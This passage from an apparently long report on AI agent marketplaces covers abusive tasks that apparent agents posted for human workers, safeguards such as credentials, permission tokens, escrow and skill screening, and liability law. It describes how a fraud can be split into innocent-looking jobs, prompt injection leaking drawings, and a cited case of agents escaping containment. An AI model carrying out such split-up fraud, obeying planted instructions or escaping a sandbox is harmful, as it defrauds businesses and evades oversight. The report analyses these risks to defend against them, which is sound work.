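| Fraudulent accounts | 8 | $13 | Opening Gmail accounts in bulk |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account, with places for 500 workers |
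| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through someone's referral link |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews as somebody else |
| Getting around login checks | 1 | $60 | Helping with one-time passcodes |

The classes contain 35 tasks, but elsewhere the researchers count 51 abusive tasks and don't explain the difference. The abusive share of the market was therefore between about 12% and 17%. Some of the labels are also debatable. The largest class includes a request for photographs of a glacier with location data attached, which could be part of a plan to track somebody or for a study of glaciers.

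Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that a person can write a short program to post tasks, so posting through software doesn't prove that an AI agent decided to post. Some accounts did behave like automated ones. One posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart, and others told workers to send their results to addresses where a program would collect them. An account named "Cursor Agent", after a popular coding tool, posted seven software and design jobs, perhaps without its user's knowledge. The researchers found no sign that an attacker had taken over somebody else's agent to post tasks, though they think the site's design would allow it.

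The workers couldn't tell who was hiring them. The site described the client as human in 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 that came through software. The workers also had little protection. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page, as a task required, and sent proof, but the client never accepted the application or paid. A client can get free labour from every applicant this way.

Few of these jobs seem to have led to payment. Clients filled 295 of the 12,049 places they offered, about 2.4%. The study is therefore better evidence of what clients tried to buy than of harm they caused. Seven simple rules, mostly based on keywords, would have flagged 51 abusive tasks and one innocent one. The researchers wrote those rules after labelling the same tasks, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. Still, the rules' success suggests that many clients made little effort to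 hide what they wanted.

### Splitting a harmful project into innocent jobs

A more careful client would split the harmful job among several agents. Suppose a fraudster wants the pump firm's Polish distributors to pay their next invoices into the wrong bank account. One agent could compile a list of the distributors, and another could find out who handles payments at each. A third could design an invoice, and a fourth could translate a letter announcing new bank details. Honest companies order jobs like these too, and the fraud exists only once the client puts the results together.

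Mehta and Deshkumar constructed similar scenarios with human workers, based on the kinds of task they had seen. In one, the client pays one worker to create verified accounts and another to appear in job interviews as the person the accounts describe. The workers never meet and don't need to know about each other. In another, a worker phones an organisation with a script, believing the call is routine research, and the client later uses the answers to deceive the organisation.

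The human worker reading the script may find the questions odd and refuse to continue. But Tomašev and colleagues argue that AI agents have a wide "zone of indifference", a term from research on organisations for the instructions someone follows without questioning them. A model's safety training may stop it from writing a plainly fraudulent letter, but a request just to translate a notice about new bank details breaks no rule.

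Longer delegation chains make this worse, because each handover removes some of the context that might have raised suspicion. An honest agent in the middle of the chain could hire others for a fraud it hasn't detected.

Suppliers can't solve this by refusing every job that might be part of a fraud. If one in every thousand letters about bank details came from a fraudster, a translation agent that refused them all would turn away 999 honest customers to stop one dishonest one, who could go to another supplier. The agent could ask what the letter was for, but the fraudster would lie. The four jobs look suspicious only to someone who can see that the same client ordered them all. A marketplace that handled all four is more likely to see this than anyone else involved.

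## What rules could a marketplace set to keep trade trustworthy?

A marketplace can decide which agents to list, what a supplier must show before it gets paid, and who settles disputes. Some marketplaces set few such rules. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) reviewed the Agentverse marketplace and found a payment protocol and a single star rating, but no arbitration for failed jobs, no enforceable service guarantees, no insurance and no check on who runs an agent. Researchers have proposed ways to fill these gaps, but have tested most of them only in the laboratory or not at all.

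### How much protection does a job need?

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues argue that safeguards should depend on the task. They list eleven characteristics of a task, and three matter most here. Verifiability is how easily and cheaply the client can check the result. Reversibility is how far anyone can undo the task's effects. Contextuality is how much background information the supplier needs and how sensitive that information is.

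The manual is hard to verify because nobody at the pump firm reads Polish. Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which the client keeps dividing a job until each part has a check that suits it. A simple program could compare every number in the two versions and catch a pressure limit that changed from 6 bar to 60. A Polish-speaking engineer could read just the safety warnings, which might fill two pages. The firm can correct mistakes for free until it prints the manual, so the strictest check should come just before printing. Most of the text will be public anyway, so the firm can show it to a stranger after removing the drawings of its unreleased pump.

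Safeguards for a bank transfer have to work before the payment. Suppose a firm's agent hires a bookkeeping agent to pay a $5,000 invoice. The firm can easily check the amount and the account in the bank's records afterward, but by then it may be unable to get the money back. Tomašev and colleagues recommend a permission that covers only the task and expires with it, plus explicit confirmation from a person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends human approval for irreversible or high-value deals.

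The bookkeeping agent might pass the job to a subcontractor. For this case, Tomašev and colleagues propose a "liability firebreak", a point at which an agent must either accept full liability for what its subcontractors do or stop and ask the human principal for new authority.

Nobody has tested the framework in a live market, and it depends on someone classifying the job correctly. For example, a job to translate a letter about new bank details looks harmless and reversible, even when a fraudster has ordered it.

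### Who stands behind the agent?

Many safeguards fail if a supplier can cheat and return under a new name. A marketplace can prevent this by requiring each agent to prove which person or company it acts for. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) compares this to the checks banks make on new customers and calls it "know your agent".

The usual design is a verifiable credential, a digital certificate with a cryptographic signature. The marketplace might check the translation company's registration and sign a credential for its agent. The agent stores the credential and shows it to clients, who can confirm that nobody has altered it. Tomašev and colleagues note in "Virtual Agent Economies" that a client should trust the credential only if it trusts the issuer.

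With such credentials, a marketplace could see that one company owned both the translation agent and the agent checking its work, and refuse to let the company do both jobs. The marketplace could also count all of a company's accounts as one reviewer.

If a credential covers only the company, an operator can keep it after replacing a good model with a cheap one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that expire, that agents can't transfer and that operators renew when the underlying model changes. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity card with separate signatures for the developer, the code, the operator and the setting in which the agent runs. An attacker who took over the operator's systems then couldn't pass off different code as the original. The paper describes the design but includes no performance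 tests.

Verifying a company's identity doesn't show that it is reliable, since a registered company can still translate badly. There also seems to be no study of how much fraud identity credentials prevent in agent markets.

One objection to making every agent's owner public is privacy, since rivals could learn that the pump firm was preparing to enter Poland before it had sold any pumps there. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) reports that identity companies treat "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement, but it describes an alternative within China's national identity infrastructure that splits up the information linking an agent to its owner. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests credentials that prove one fact and hide the rest, so a client could prove it has enough money without showing its bank balance. Tomašev and colleagues also discuss proof of personhood,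 which shows that an account belongs to a unique human, for instance through an iris scan. This would make fake reviewers harder to create, but a cheated client might still not know whom to pursue.

Identity checks can also favour large firms. Suppose a check costs a supplier $200. A company that does 10,000 jobs a year spends two cents per job on it, while a newcomer with 20 jobs spends $10. A marketplace could let newcomers start without the full check but limit them to small jobs. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a similar cap on the value of transactions for agents that haven't yet earned trust.

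### Can screening keep dangerous skills out?

Marketplaces already screen skills automatically, with very different results. ClawHub's scanners flagged 46.8% of its skills as suspicious, compared with 23% at Skills.sh and 6% at SkillsDirectory. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) studied 238,180 skills from the three marketplaces and the code-sharing site GitHub to explain these figures.

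Much of the difference comes from the scanners. When Holzbauer and colleagues ran one Cisco scanner on skills from both marketplaces, it flagged 16.7% of those from ClawHub and 14.0% of those from Skills.sh. Scanners also disagree about individual skills. When five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh, at least one scanner flagged 8,402. Of those, 6,032 were flagged by only one scanner and 33 by all five.

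Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that scanners raise false alarms because they look at each skill in isolation. A skill that reads passwords looks alarming on its own but may make sense as part of a password manager. The researchers took a sample of skills that two scanners had flagged and had a language model compare each one with the surrounding GitHub project. Of the 2,887 cases they could evaluate, 15 (0.52%) remained suspicious. They conclude that scanners greatly overestimate how many skills are malicious, and that marketplaces should treat scanner results as alerts that need further checking.

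There is good evidence of false alarms, but 0.52% is too uncertain an estimate of the share of flagged skills that are dangerous. The sample left out ClawHub, where the ClawHavoc attackers had been most active, because its skills have no GitHub project to compare them with. The language model read only short extracts from each project, and an attacker could write a convincing project around a harmful skill. The researchers inspected 18 flagged projects by hand and found them all harmless, but a sample that small could easily miss a problem affecting one project in ten.

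Checking the context of a skill cost about one cent, so a marketplace could afford to do it for every alert and then send the few remaining cases to a person. Screening agent cards would need similar follow-up, since many of the best model's alarms were false.

A skill can also change after it passes screening. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills whose listings pointed to seven abandoned GitHub projects. An attacker could have registered the old project names and supplied new code under the same listings. One of these skills had 2,032 downloads. A marketplace can prevent such a takeover by keeping its own copy of each approved version, as ClawHub does, and screening every update.

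### Limiting what a supplier can reach

Some bad suppliers will pass any screening, so it helps to limit the damage they can do. Tomašev and colleagues want an agent that hires another to hand over only the part of its own access that the new job needs. The pump firm's agent might let the translation agent read the manual until Friday. The translation agent could then let a terminology agent read the list of technical terms for an hour. It couldn't let that agent open the firm's invoices, because it can't open them itself.

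*AgentCap* (2026) shows how software can enforce this rule. Each permission is a signed digital token. When an agent passes on work, it issues a narrower token linked to its own. When the terminology agent asks for the list, the system follows the tokens back to the original permission. It checks each signature, confirms that no step added access and looks for cancelled tokens. If the firm cancels the translation agent's permission, every agent further down the chain loses access too. The rules can also limit the chain's length.

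These checks take little time. *AIP* (2026) reports that a similar system added 2.35 milliseconds to a job done by several agents, less than 0.1% of the total time, and blocked all 600 attacks in a test. Its designers have not yet tried it on real work passing between organisations. *CAPMAS* (2026) simulated chains of up to 25 steps and found that an existing web standard took about twice as long as two newer methods, because each new permission required another trip to a central server. In one of the newer methods, the tokens grew by about a third at every step and approached two megabytes by the 25th. Neither problem would matter much in a chain of three or four agents.

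*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cautions that support for narrowing permissions comes from a few early sources and isn't yet a consensus. Narrowing permissions also can't stop a supplier from copying a manual it is allowed to read, and cancelling the permission later doesn't delete the copy.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose automatically cancelling an agent's permissions if its reputation suddenly drops. This could backfire where reviews are easy to fake, because a rival could post false negative reviews to stop an agent halfway through a job such as a translation.

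A client can protect itself against harmful code by running a supplier's skill in a sandbox, a closed environment with no access to outside files or the internet. However, some skills need the internet to work. Sandboxes are already common, but they can fail. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had escaped containment.

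The client can protect the manual from the supplier by requiring the work to run inside secure hardware, which shields a program and its data from the computer's owner. Before sending the manual, the client asks the hardware to confirm that the expected program is running unmodified. This offers some protection against copying, provided the client knows that the program doesn't send the text elsewhere.

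### Ways to check the work

Secure hardware can also produce evidence about finished work. It is one of four main forms of verification, apart from simply asking an expert.

| Form of verification | What happens | What it can miss | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Software checks the result against conditions set in advance | Faults that nobody wrote a test for | Routine in programming |
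| Repeating the work | Other agents do the same job and someone compares the results | Mistakes that the agents share | Proposed for agent markets |
| Attestation by secure hardware | The hardware signs a statement about which program ran | Mistakes made by the approved program | Proposed for agent markets |
| Cryptographic proof | The supplier proves mathematically that a program ran correctly | Mistakes made by the approved program | Proposed for agent markets |

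Ethereum's validation registry, which wasn't working yet in May 2026, could in principle record the last three kinds of check.

Giving the same job to several agents works best when all correct results are identical. If three agents each get 2% of calculations wrong, independently of one another, at least two of them will be wrong on the same calculation only about 0.12% of the time. But the client has to pay for three jobs. Comparing results is also less useful for work like translation, because two good translations of a page rarely match word for word, so a mismatch wouldn't identify a bad one.

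Attestation and cryptographic proof are better suited to catching a supplier that promises an excellent model and secretly uses a cheap one. A cryptographic proof can do this without revealing the data, though producing it takes extra time and computing. Neither method can confirm that the Polish text is correct, because an excellent model can still write 60 bar by mistake.

The pump firm needs a competent checker, but the checking agent earns $10 whether or not it reads the manual. A marketplace could test checkers by occasionally planting known errors and paying only those that find enough of them.

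Tomašev and colleagues want each supplier in a delegation chain to check the agents it hires and pass signed evidence of those checks to its client. The pump firm would then examine the translation agent's own work and its evidence that the terminology was sound. If the evidence proved false, the firm would hold the translation agent responsible, and that agent could seek compensation from its subcontractor.

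Chiu and colleagues conjecture that good verification would leave suppliers competing on price alone, but they didn't test this because AI-Work doesn't include verification. The conjecture is most plausible when work either passes or fails. If a check shows that one correct translation reads much better than another, suppliers can still charge more for quality. Reputation would also remain valuable wherever checking costs more than trusting a supplier with a good record.

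### Who holds the money, and who settles disputes?

Escrow protects the supplier from a client that can't pay, and the client from a supplier that takes the money and disappears. *TessPay* (2026) proposes a system that releases the money only after checking evidence that the agent did the task, such as a signed statement from secure hardware. This works for a task like fetching a document from a particular website, but it can't settle a dispute about quality, such as whether a text is written in good Polish.

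To handle such disputes, Tomašev and colleagues would also take a deposit from the supplier, as in AgentBond's design. The work counts as acceptable unless the client objects within a set period and puts down a matching deposit. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money.

The client's deposit discourages false complaints, but it can also discourage honest ones. Suppose both deposits are $30, and a client that wins gets back its deposit and the $30 price. If it loses, it forfeits the deposit. Complaining then makes financial sense only if the client thinks it is more likely to win than lose. A pump firm that merely suspects a bad translation might not complain. A smaller deposit would encourage it to do so, but would also make false complaints cheaper for dishonest clients.

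The panel costs money too. Freelancers in the Remote Labor Index earned $22 an hour on average, and at that rate, paying one panelist for an hour would use up most of the $30 in dispute. Arbitration and cancellation periods also work only at human speed, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out, so the firm may have printed the manual by the time a panel meets.

A marketplace that handles escrow already has a record of who paid for each job, so it can accept one rating per completed job and reject the rest with almost no extra work. Xiong and colleagues recommend that ERC-8004 require evidence of a settled payment or a confirmed task for each review, or at least show how many reviews have such evidence.

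Dishonest suppliers could still pay the marketplace's fee and hire themselves to earn ratings, but identity checks might expose them. Ratings from genuine jobs can also mislead because, as Tomašev and colleagues note, an agent can build a good reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk jobs. Ratings would be more useful if they showed the type and value of each job.

### Rules for bidding and pay

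A marketplace can also influence prices and effort through its auction rules. In AI-Work, suppliers bid higher when the platform kept winning prices secret, and clients did better when pay depended on quality. Secrecy therefore leaves suppliers more money for careful work, but clients pay more, and suppliers need not spend the extra money on quality. Tying pay to quality addresses that problem, provided the marketplace can measure quality and both sides accept the measurement.

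The formula for ranking bids can matter even more. Chiu and colleagues varied the weight on price in tests with GPT-5 agents prompted to think strategically. The agents asked for an average of 93% of the posted budget when the weight was 0.1 and 62% when it was 0.9. A marketplace that always ranks the cheapest bid first favors low prices, even if its other rules are about quality.

A limit on jobs per agent keeps one popular supplier from taking all the work and gives newcomers a chance, but it sends some clients to their second choice. An operator could avoid the limit by listing several copies of its agent, so the limit has to apply to each operator, which again requires identity checks.

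### What protection can a 32-cent job afford?

The average x402 payment on Base was 32 cents, and a $1.50 check would cost almost five times that. For short, predictable jobs with little at stake, Tomašev and colleagues recommend skipping most of the negotiation and checking in their framework, because the overhead could exceed the value of the work.

A marketplace can keep some protection by checking one job in 50 at random, which cuts the cost of checking to 3 cents per job, about 9% of the price. If the check catches eight faults out of ten, a supplier that delivers rubbish has a 1.6% chance of being caught on each job. Cheating gains the supplier at most 32 cents per job, so it doesn't pay on a single job if the supplier loses a deposit of more than $20 when caught.

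But agents work so fast that a supplier could deliver 1,000 worthless results in an hour, collect $320 before the first check finished, and then give up its $20 deposit. The marketplace would have to delay payment until it had checked the sample, or require a larger deposit from suppliers with many open jobs.

Deposits are cheap for suppliers that have the money. At 5% interest, locking up $30 for three days costs about 1.2 cents. But a supplier with 1,000 such jobs open at once needs $30,000, which a large company can find more easily than a newcomer.

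Hua and colleagues built a working system in which deposits work like insurance. An agent's provider makes a specific promise, such as emailing only people on an approved list, and locks up money to back it. Software records the agent's actions and stores digital fingerprints of the records on a blockchain so that the provider can't secretly change them. A user who believes the agent broke the promise files a claim with a small deposit. An independent verifier checks the records and decides whether the user gets a fixed payout. If the provider doesn't produce matching records within three days, the user wins automatically.

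Hua and colleagues tested the system on 709 agent runs in which the agent had broken a rule or an attack had succeeded. It detected a violation in 63.6% of them, and in 79.8% when agents kept better records. It raised false alarms in about 7% of the runs without a violation.

These averages combine very different results. The system caught more than 90% of the successful attacks in one benchmark, where the attacker had a specific goal such as sending money to a certain account. In the other two, which involved customer service and office work, it caught about 18% of violations with ordinary records and 59% with better ones.

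Recording a session cost about half a cent, which is affordable even for a 32-cent job. But the insurance covers only rules that software can check, so it could pay out if an agent emailed the manual to a stranger, not if the agent translated it badly. It also depends on the provider installing the recording software honestly, and it doesn't cover work passed to agents without that software. Hua and colleagues add that a provider could deliberately break its own promise and claim the payout, emptying the fund before real users needed it.

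Ordinary insurance, with a premium on every job, could cover a wider range of losses. If 1% of 32-cent jobs had a fault, refunding the price would cost about a third of a cent per job. If each fault led to a $100 reprint, full cover would cost at least $1 per job, about three times the price. Insurance makes cheap work practical if mistakes cost little, but otherwise the client has to pay for more protection or do the work itself.

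Tomašev and colleagues warn that this could make safety a "luxury good", with poorer users relying on unchecked agents. They want a minimum level of reliability for everyone, and compulsory checks for tasks such as financial transactions and handling health data. A marketplace could adopt these rules on its own. But if the rules raised its prices by 10%, clients and suppliers could move to a marketplace without them, and the person hurt by a wrong pressure limit might never have used either marketplace.

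## Who answers for the harm, and what are governments doing?

If a hired agent causes a business to lose money, the business's best claim would usually be for breach of contract against the company that runs the agent. That claim is worth little if the contract limits damages to the fee, or if nobody can find the company. By early December 2026 governments had published guidance on agents that deal with outsiders, but legislators had written most of the binding law with people or simpler software in mind.

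### One leak, five companies

Suppose the pump firm is American, and its agent fails to remove the drawings of the unreleased pump before sending the manual. The translation agent emails the drawings to a competitor, which releases a similar pump first, and the firm loses $200,000 in sales. The firm could try to recover the money from the translation agent's operator, the developer of the model behind the agent, the marketplace or the payment service. It might also owe money if another company helped design the pump and the firm had promised to keep the drawings secret.

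The operator is the obvious party to sue because it took the job. If the contract required confidentiality, the firm only has to show that the operator broke its promise, not that it was careless. But the two agents may never have discussed confidentiality. The operator would also cite its own terms, and software suppliers' terms often cap damages at what the customer paid, which here is $30. US courts often enforce such caps between businesses, though usually not for deliberate wrongdoing.

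If the operator sold the drawings, the firm could also sue it for misusing a trade secret. The firm could sue the competitor too, if the competitor knew or should have known where the drawings came from. But trade secret law protects only information that its owner took reasonable steps to keep secret, and the competitor would point out that the firm had sent the drawings to a stranger.

The operator would struggle to blame its software by saying it never told its agent to email anyone. Under agency law, a company answers for what its human agents do with actual authority, which it gave them, or apparent authority, which its conduct led others to assume. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard reference for US courts, instead treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own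 actions, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812 to a passenger the chatbot had misinformed about a refund.

The operator has a better defence if an attacker planted the instruction to send the drawings. To win a negligence claim, the firm would have to show that the operator failed to take reasonable care and that this caused foreseeable harm. Prompt injection is well known, so the harm was foreseeable, but there is no settled standard for how much protection is reasonable. Many US states also have an economic loss rule, under which a business that has lost only money generally must rely on its contract.

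The developer has no contract with the pump firm. The firm could argue that the model was a defective product because it followed a planted instruction. The developer would answer that it supplied a service, that the operator chose to let the agent send email, and that the firm's only loss was financial. The last argument would probably succeed in most US courts, because product liability mainly covers injuries and damaged property.

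The marketplace would argue that it only introduced the two sides. If the supplier's agent card contained false claims, the marketplace could also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally stops US courts from treating a website as the publisher of what others post there. It would be more exposed to liability for its own promises and statements, such as labelling the supplier "vetted" without checking anything.

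The payment service has the strongest defence, since the leak could have happened even if the $30 had never arrived. The service may still help the firm, because it might know who received the money.

The company that helped design the pump could sue the pump firm for breaking its promise of secrecy. A business usually doesn't have to pay for an independent contractor's negligence, but that rule wouldn't excuse the firm from its own contract. Saying that an AI agent had picked the supplier wouldn't help the firm either.

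Recovering the money gets harder if the translation agent passed the drawings to a terminology agent that leaked them. The pump firm has no contract with the terminology agent's operator, so it would sue the translation company, which would then sue the operator. If the translation company promised full compensation but the operator capped damages at $5, the translation company would bear $199,995 of the loss. If the translation company couldn't pay, the pump firm would bear most of the loss.

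### Can two programs make a contract?

All these contract claims assume that a contract exists, although nobody at either company approved it. US law has long allowed for this. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by every state except New York, calls a program that acts without a person's review an "electronic agent". Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also recognises these contracts, provided the program's action is legally attributable to the party it would bind.

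It is less clear when a company can escape a deal that its software shouldn't have made. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives an example in which a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on computer servers, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start of several days of negotiation, agrees to a price above $10,000. The seller could not have known about the change, so it has a strong argument that the buyer is bound.

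The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets a person undo some mistakes made while dealing with a program that offered no chance to correct them. That rule doesn't cover mistakes between two programs, so the companies using them have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

Singapore's highest court applied that law to software in 2020. After a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, a customer's trading program sold ether for about 250 times its market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and the customer sued. The majority looked at what the programmer knew and believed when he wrote the program. It found that he hadn't set out to exploit such an error and held that the contracts stood.

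This test works for a program that follows fixed rules, because its author decided in advance how it would respond. It is harder to apply to a language model, because the developer and the user may both have had no belief about the deal it later made. A United Nations commission proposed another approach in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. Under an optional article, one side can't rely on an automated action if the other side couldn't reasonably have expected it and the first side knew or should have known that. A price 250 times too high might fail this test, while the server order would probably pass. The model law has legal force only in countries that enact it.

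### What the EU's new product liability rules change

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. It makes clear that software is a product, including AI systems and software that customers use online. Free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity is exempt.

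Under the directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. A manufacturer also remains responsible for defects caused by later updates it controls, which could matter when an operator replaces the model behind an agent.

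None of this would help with the leaked drawings, because companies can't claim under the directive and lost sales don't count as damage. The directive covers death and injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of data not used professionally.

The directive is more relevant to the wrong pressure limit. Suppose a gardener in Poland follows a manual that gives 60 bar instead of 6, and the pump bursts. The gardener can sue the pump firm, because a product's instructions help determine whether it is defective. Since the firm is outside the EU, the gardener can also sue the importer.

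A claim against the translation agent's operator would be much harder, because the directive doesn't treat information as a product. The EU's Court of Justice took this view under the old rules in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the mistake didn't make the newspaper a defective product. In the pump case, the firm or its importer would probably have to compensate the gardener, and the firm could then recover money from the translator only through their $30 contract.

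The European Commission also proposed a directive that would have made negligence involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Negligence claims still depend on each country's law.

### Other binding rules

Some US states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* explains that California's law has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws are mainly meant to prevent catastrophes. They might make the model behind a translation agent safer, but they don't give the pump firm a simple way to recover its losses.

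Competition law already applies to companies that use agents to set prices. Since January 2026, California has also specifically prohibited using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade. That ban could apply to translation companies that agree to use the same pricing service. It is harder to hold companies liable when their agents keep prices high merely by watching each other, because US law generally requires proof of an agreement.

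Payment rules have a similar gap. Under US Regulation E, banks must refund consumers for most unauthorised transfers, but generally not if the customer gave the login to someone who then moved the money. The regulation defines a person as a human or an organisation, so it is unclear how this exception applies to an AI agent. Regulation E doesn't protect business accounts such as the pump firm's.

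### Australia's framework for agents that deal with outsiders

The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, wrote *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (10 August 2026) for the Australian government. The document offers guidance to policymakers, researchers, standards bodies and organisations that use agents, but creates no legal duties.

The framework has three tiers, based on the minimum set of rules that any two interacting agents share. In the first, one organisation controls every agent, as when the pump firm uses its own sub-agents. The main risks are misunderstandings, errors that pass from agent to agent, and more activity than people can supervise. The organisation can deal with most of these itself, for example by making agents exchange structured forms instead of free text.

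In the second tier, several organisations accept common rules, such as a marketplace's terms of service. The risks now include deceptive bargaining, collusion and deals that nobody authorised. Some controls depend on the marketplace. For example, it could require both agents to restate the terms of a deal before it becomes final, then give their principals time to cancel.

The third tier is the open internet, where agents may share no rules. One agent can pose as many, and a harmful instruction can spread through a tool that unrelated companies use. In theory, agents could copy themselves and keep running with nobody in charge. The Gradient Institute advises organisations to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile. They can confine their own agents to narrow tasks, or deal with other agents through identity and reputation services that both sides have joined voluntarily.

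The pump firm could use the framework to decide whether to hire a stranger. If the job needs a shared identity system or a way to resolve disputes, and neither exists, a better prompt for the firm's own agent won't solve the problem.

For liability, the most important risk is a "broken attribution chain". After the leak, an investigator needs both the pump firm's record of sending the drawings and the translation company's separate record of what its agent did next. The Gradient Institute recommends shared identities, records that each company signs, and a common log that nobody can secretly alter. A company can still sign a false record, but it then can't easily change its account in court.

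The framework doesn't examine cases in which a person breaks the agreed rules, so it covers an agent that leaks the drawings by mistake but not an operator that tells its agent to sell them. The evidence for its later tiers is also weaker, because the businesses that the Gradient Institute consulted rarely connected agents deliberately, and many of the failures it describes come from simulations and security tests.

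### Guidance from other countries

Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The voluntary framework advises organisations to limit an agent's access before using it, make specific people accountable for it, apply technical controls throughout its use, and teach users its limits. Australia's cybersecurity agency and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance have also published advice on adopting agents carefully.

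The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on agent standards in early 2026. It also asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents and control what they may do. Common standards could help the pump firm confirm which company runs a translation agent, but they wouldn't determine who pays for a leak. A court might eventually use the standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

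Competition and financial regulators have mostly explained or reviewed existing duties. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority told businesses in March 2026 that they are responsible under consumer law for what their AI agents do, even if another company supplied them. Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines in November 2025 for how financial firms should manage AI risks, including those from agents. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began a review in January 2026 of how AI could change retail finance, including through agents that act for customers.

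### What Congress is considering

US federal policy still relies largely on voluntary commitments. In September, the heads of major AI companies signed an accord with President Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

The SAFE AI Act is the proposal that bears most directly on agent markets. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

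The pump firm is a third party to the developer, so this could give it a claim it now lacks. If the model sent the drawings to the competitor without anyone telling it to, the developer might have to pay. If the operator had ordered the agent to sell them, the developer would argue the action was intended. A planted instruction would be a harder case, because the attacker intended the leak but neither the developer nor the operator did.

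One argument for this rule is that the developer can improve the model for everyone and is more likely than a small operator to be able to pay for the harm. The main objection is that the developer doesn't choose the agent's permissions or see every job. Honest users would also end up paying. If one job in a million led to a $200,000 loss, covering it would add 20 cents to the average price of a job, which is trivial for a $30 translation but more than half the price of a 32-cent job.

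The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, is one of two other US proposals that would extend product liability to AI. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains that developers could face claims for defective design, failure to warn, broken warranties and strict liability. A company that deploys a model could be liable if it misused the model or substantially changed it without permission. Otherwise, it could ask the court to dismiss the case against it if the developer was solvent and within the court's jurisdiction. The translation company might therefore escape a product liability claim even though it had given its agent access to email.

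Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft from March 2026 would do more for the pump firm. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), the draft covers financial loss, so the $200,000 might count. If the developer and the translation company had both contributed to the leak, the firm could collect the full amount from either one, which would help if the translation company had disappeared. Contract terms that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable, which might remove the $30 cap. The draft would also repeal Section 230 after two years, removing one of the marketplace's defences.

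Hashim and colleagues compare the SAFE AI Act with two other bills on frontier models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Neither approach alone would settle a dispute over a translation. Senator Mark Warner also announced a package in July that covers consumer AI agents, according to the policy podcast The Framework (2026). A business such as the pump firm might fall outside it.

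None of these proposals had become law by early December. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

### Should agents be registered, or become legal persons?

Liability rules are of little use if an injured client can't identify anyone to sue. Hadfield and Koh point out that markets rely on legal identities that people take for granted. A US company has to register with a state to use its courts, and registration makes others more willing to sign contracts with it, but there is no equivalent register for agents.

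One option is to require anyone whose agent makes contracts to register it and accept legal responsibility for everything it does. After the leak, the pump firm could look up the translation agent and find a company to sue. Hadfield and Koh worry mainly that the law rarely holds people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. Someone who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" may have little idea what it will do, and perhaps no reliable way to control it.

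Strict responsibility would give that person a good reason to set a narrower task or buy insurance. It could also discourage small firms from using agents. A dishonest operator could still register its agents to a company with no money, so a register would need to do more than check names, perhaps by requiring insurance for risky jobs.

Someone also has to run the register. The Gradient Institute compares the problem with website security, where the free service Let's Encrypt issues certificates automatically and most sites now use them. It found no organisation with the funding and authority to do the same for agents. An agent running on someone's home computer may have no company to vouch for it.

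Hadfield and Koh's other option is to make the agent itself a legal person, as the law does with corporations. The agent could then sue and be sued in its own name. It would need assets that a court could seize, so a client who couldn't find the operator might still recover some money.

Operators could use agents to avoid responsibility. The translation company could give its agent $1,000, keep the profits elsewhere and abandon the agent after a $200,000 leak. Corporations create a similar problem, but agents are also easy to copy. If the company ran 500 copies, the law would have to decide whether they were one person or 500, and whether replacing the model created a new person.

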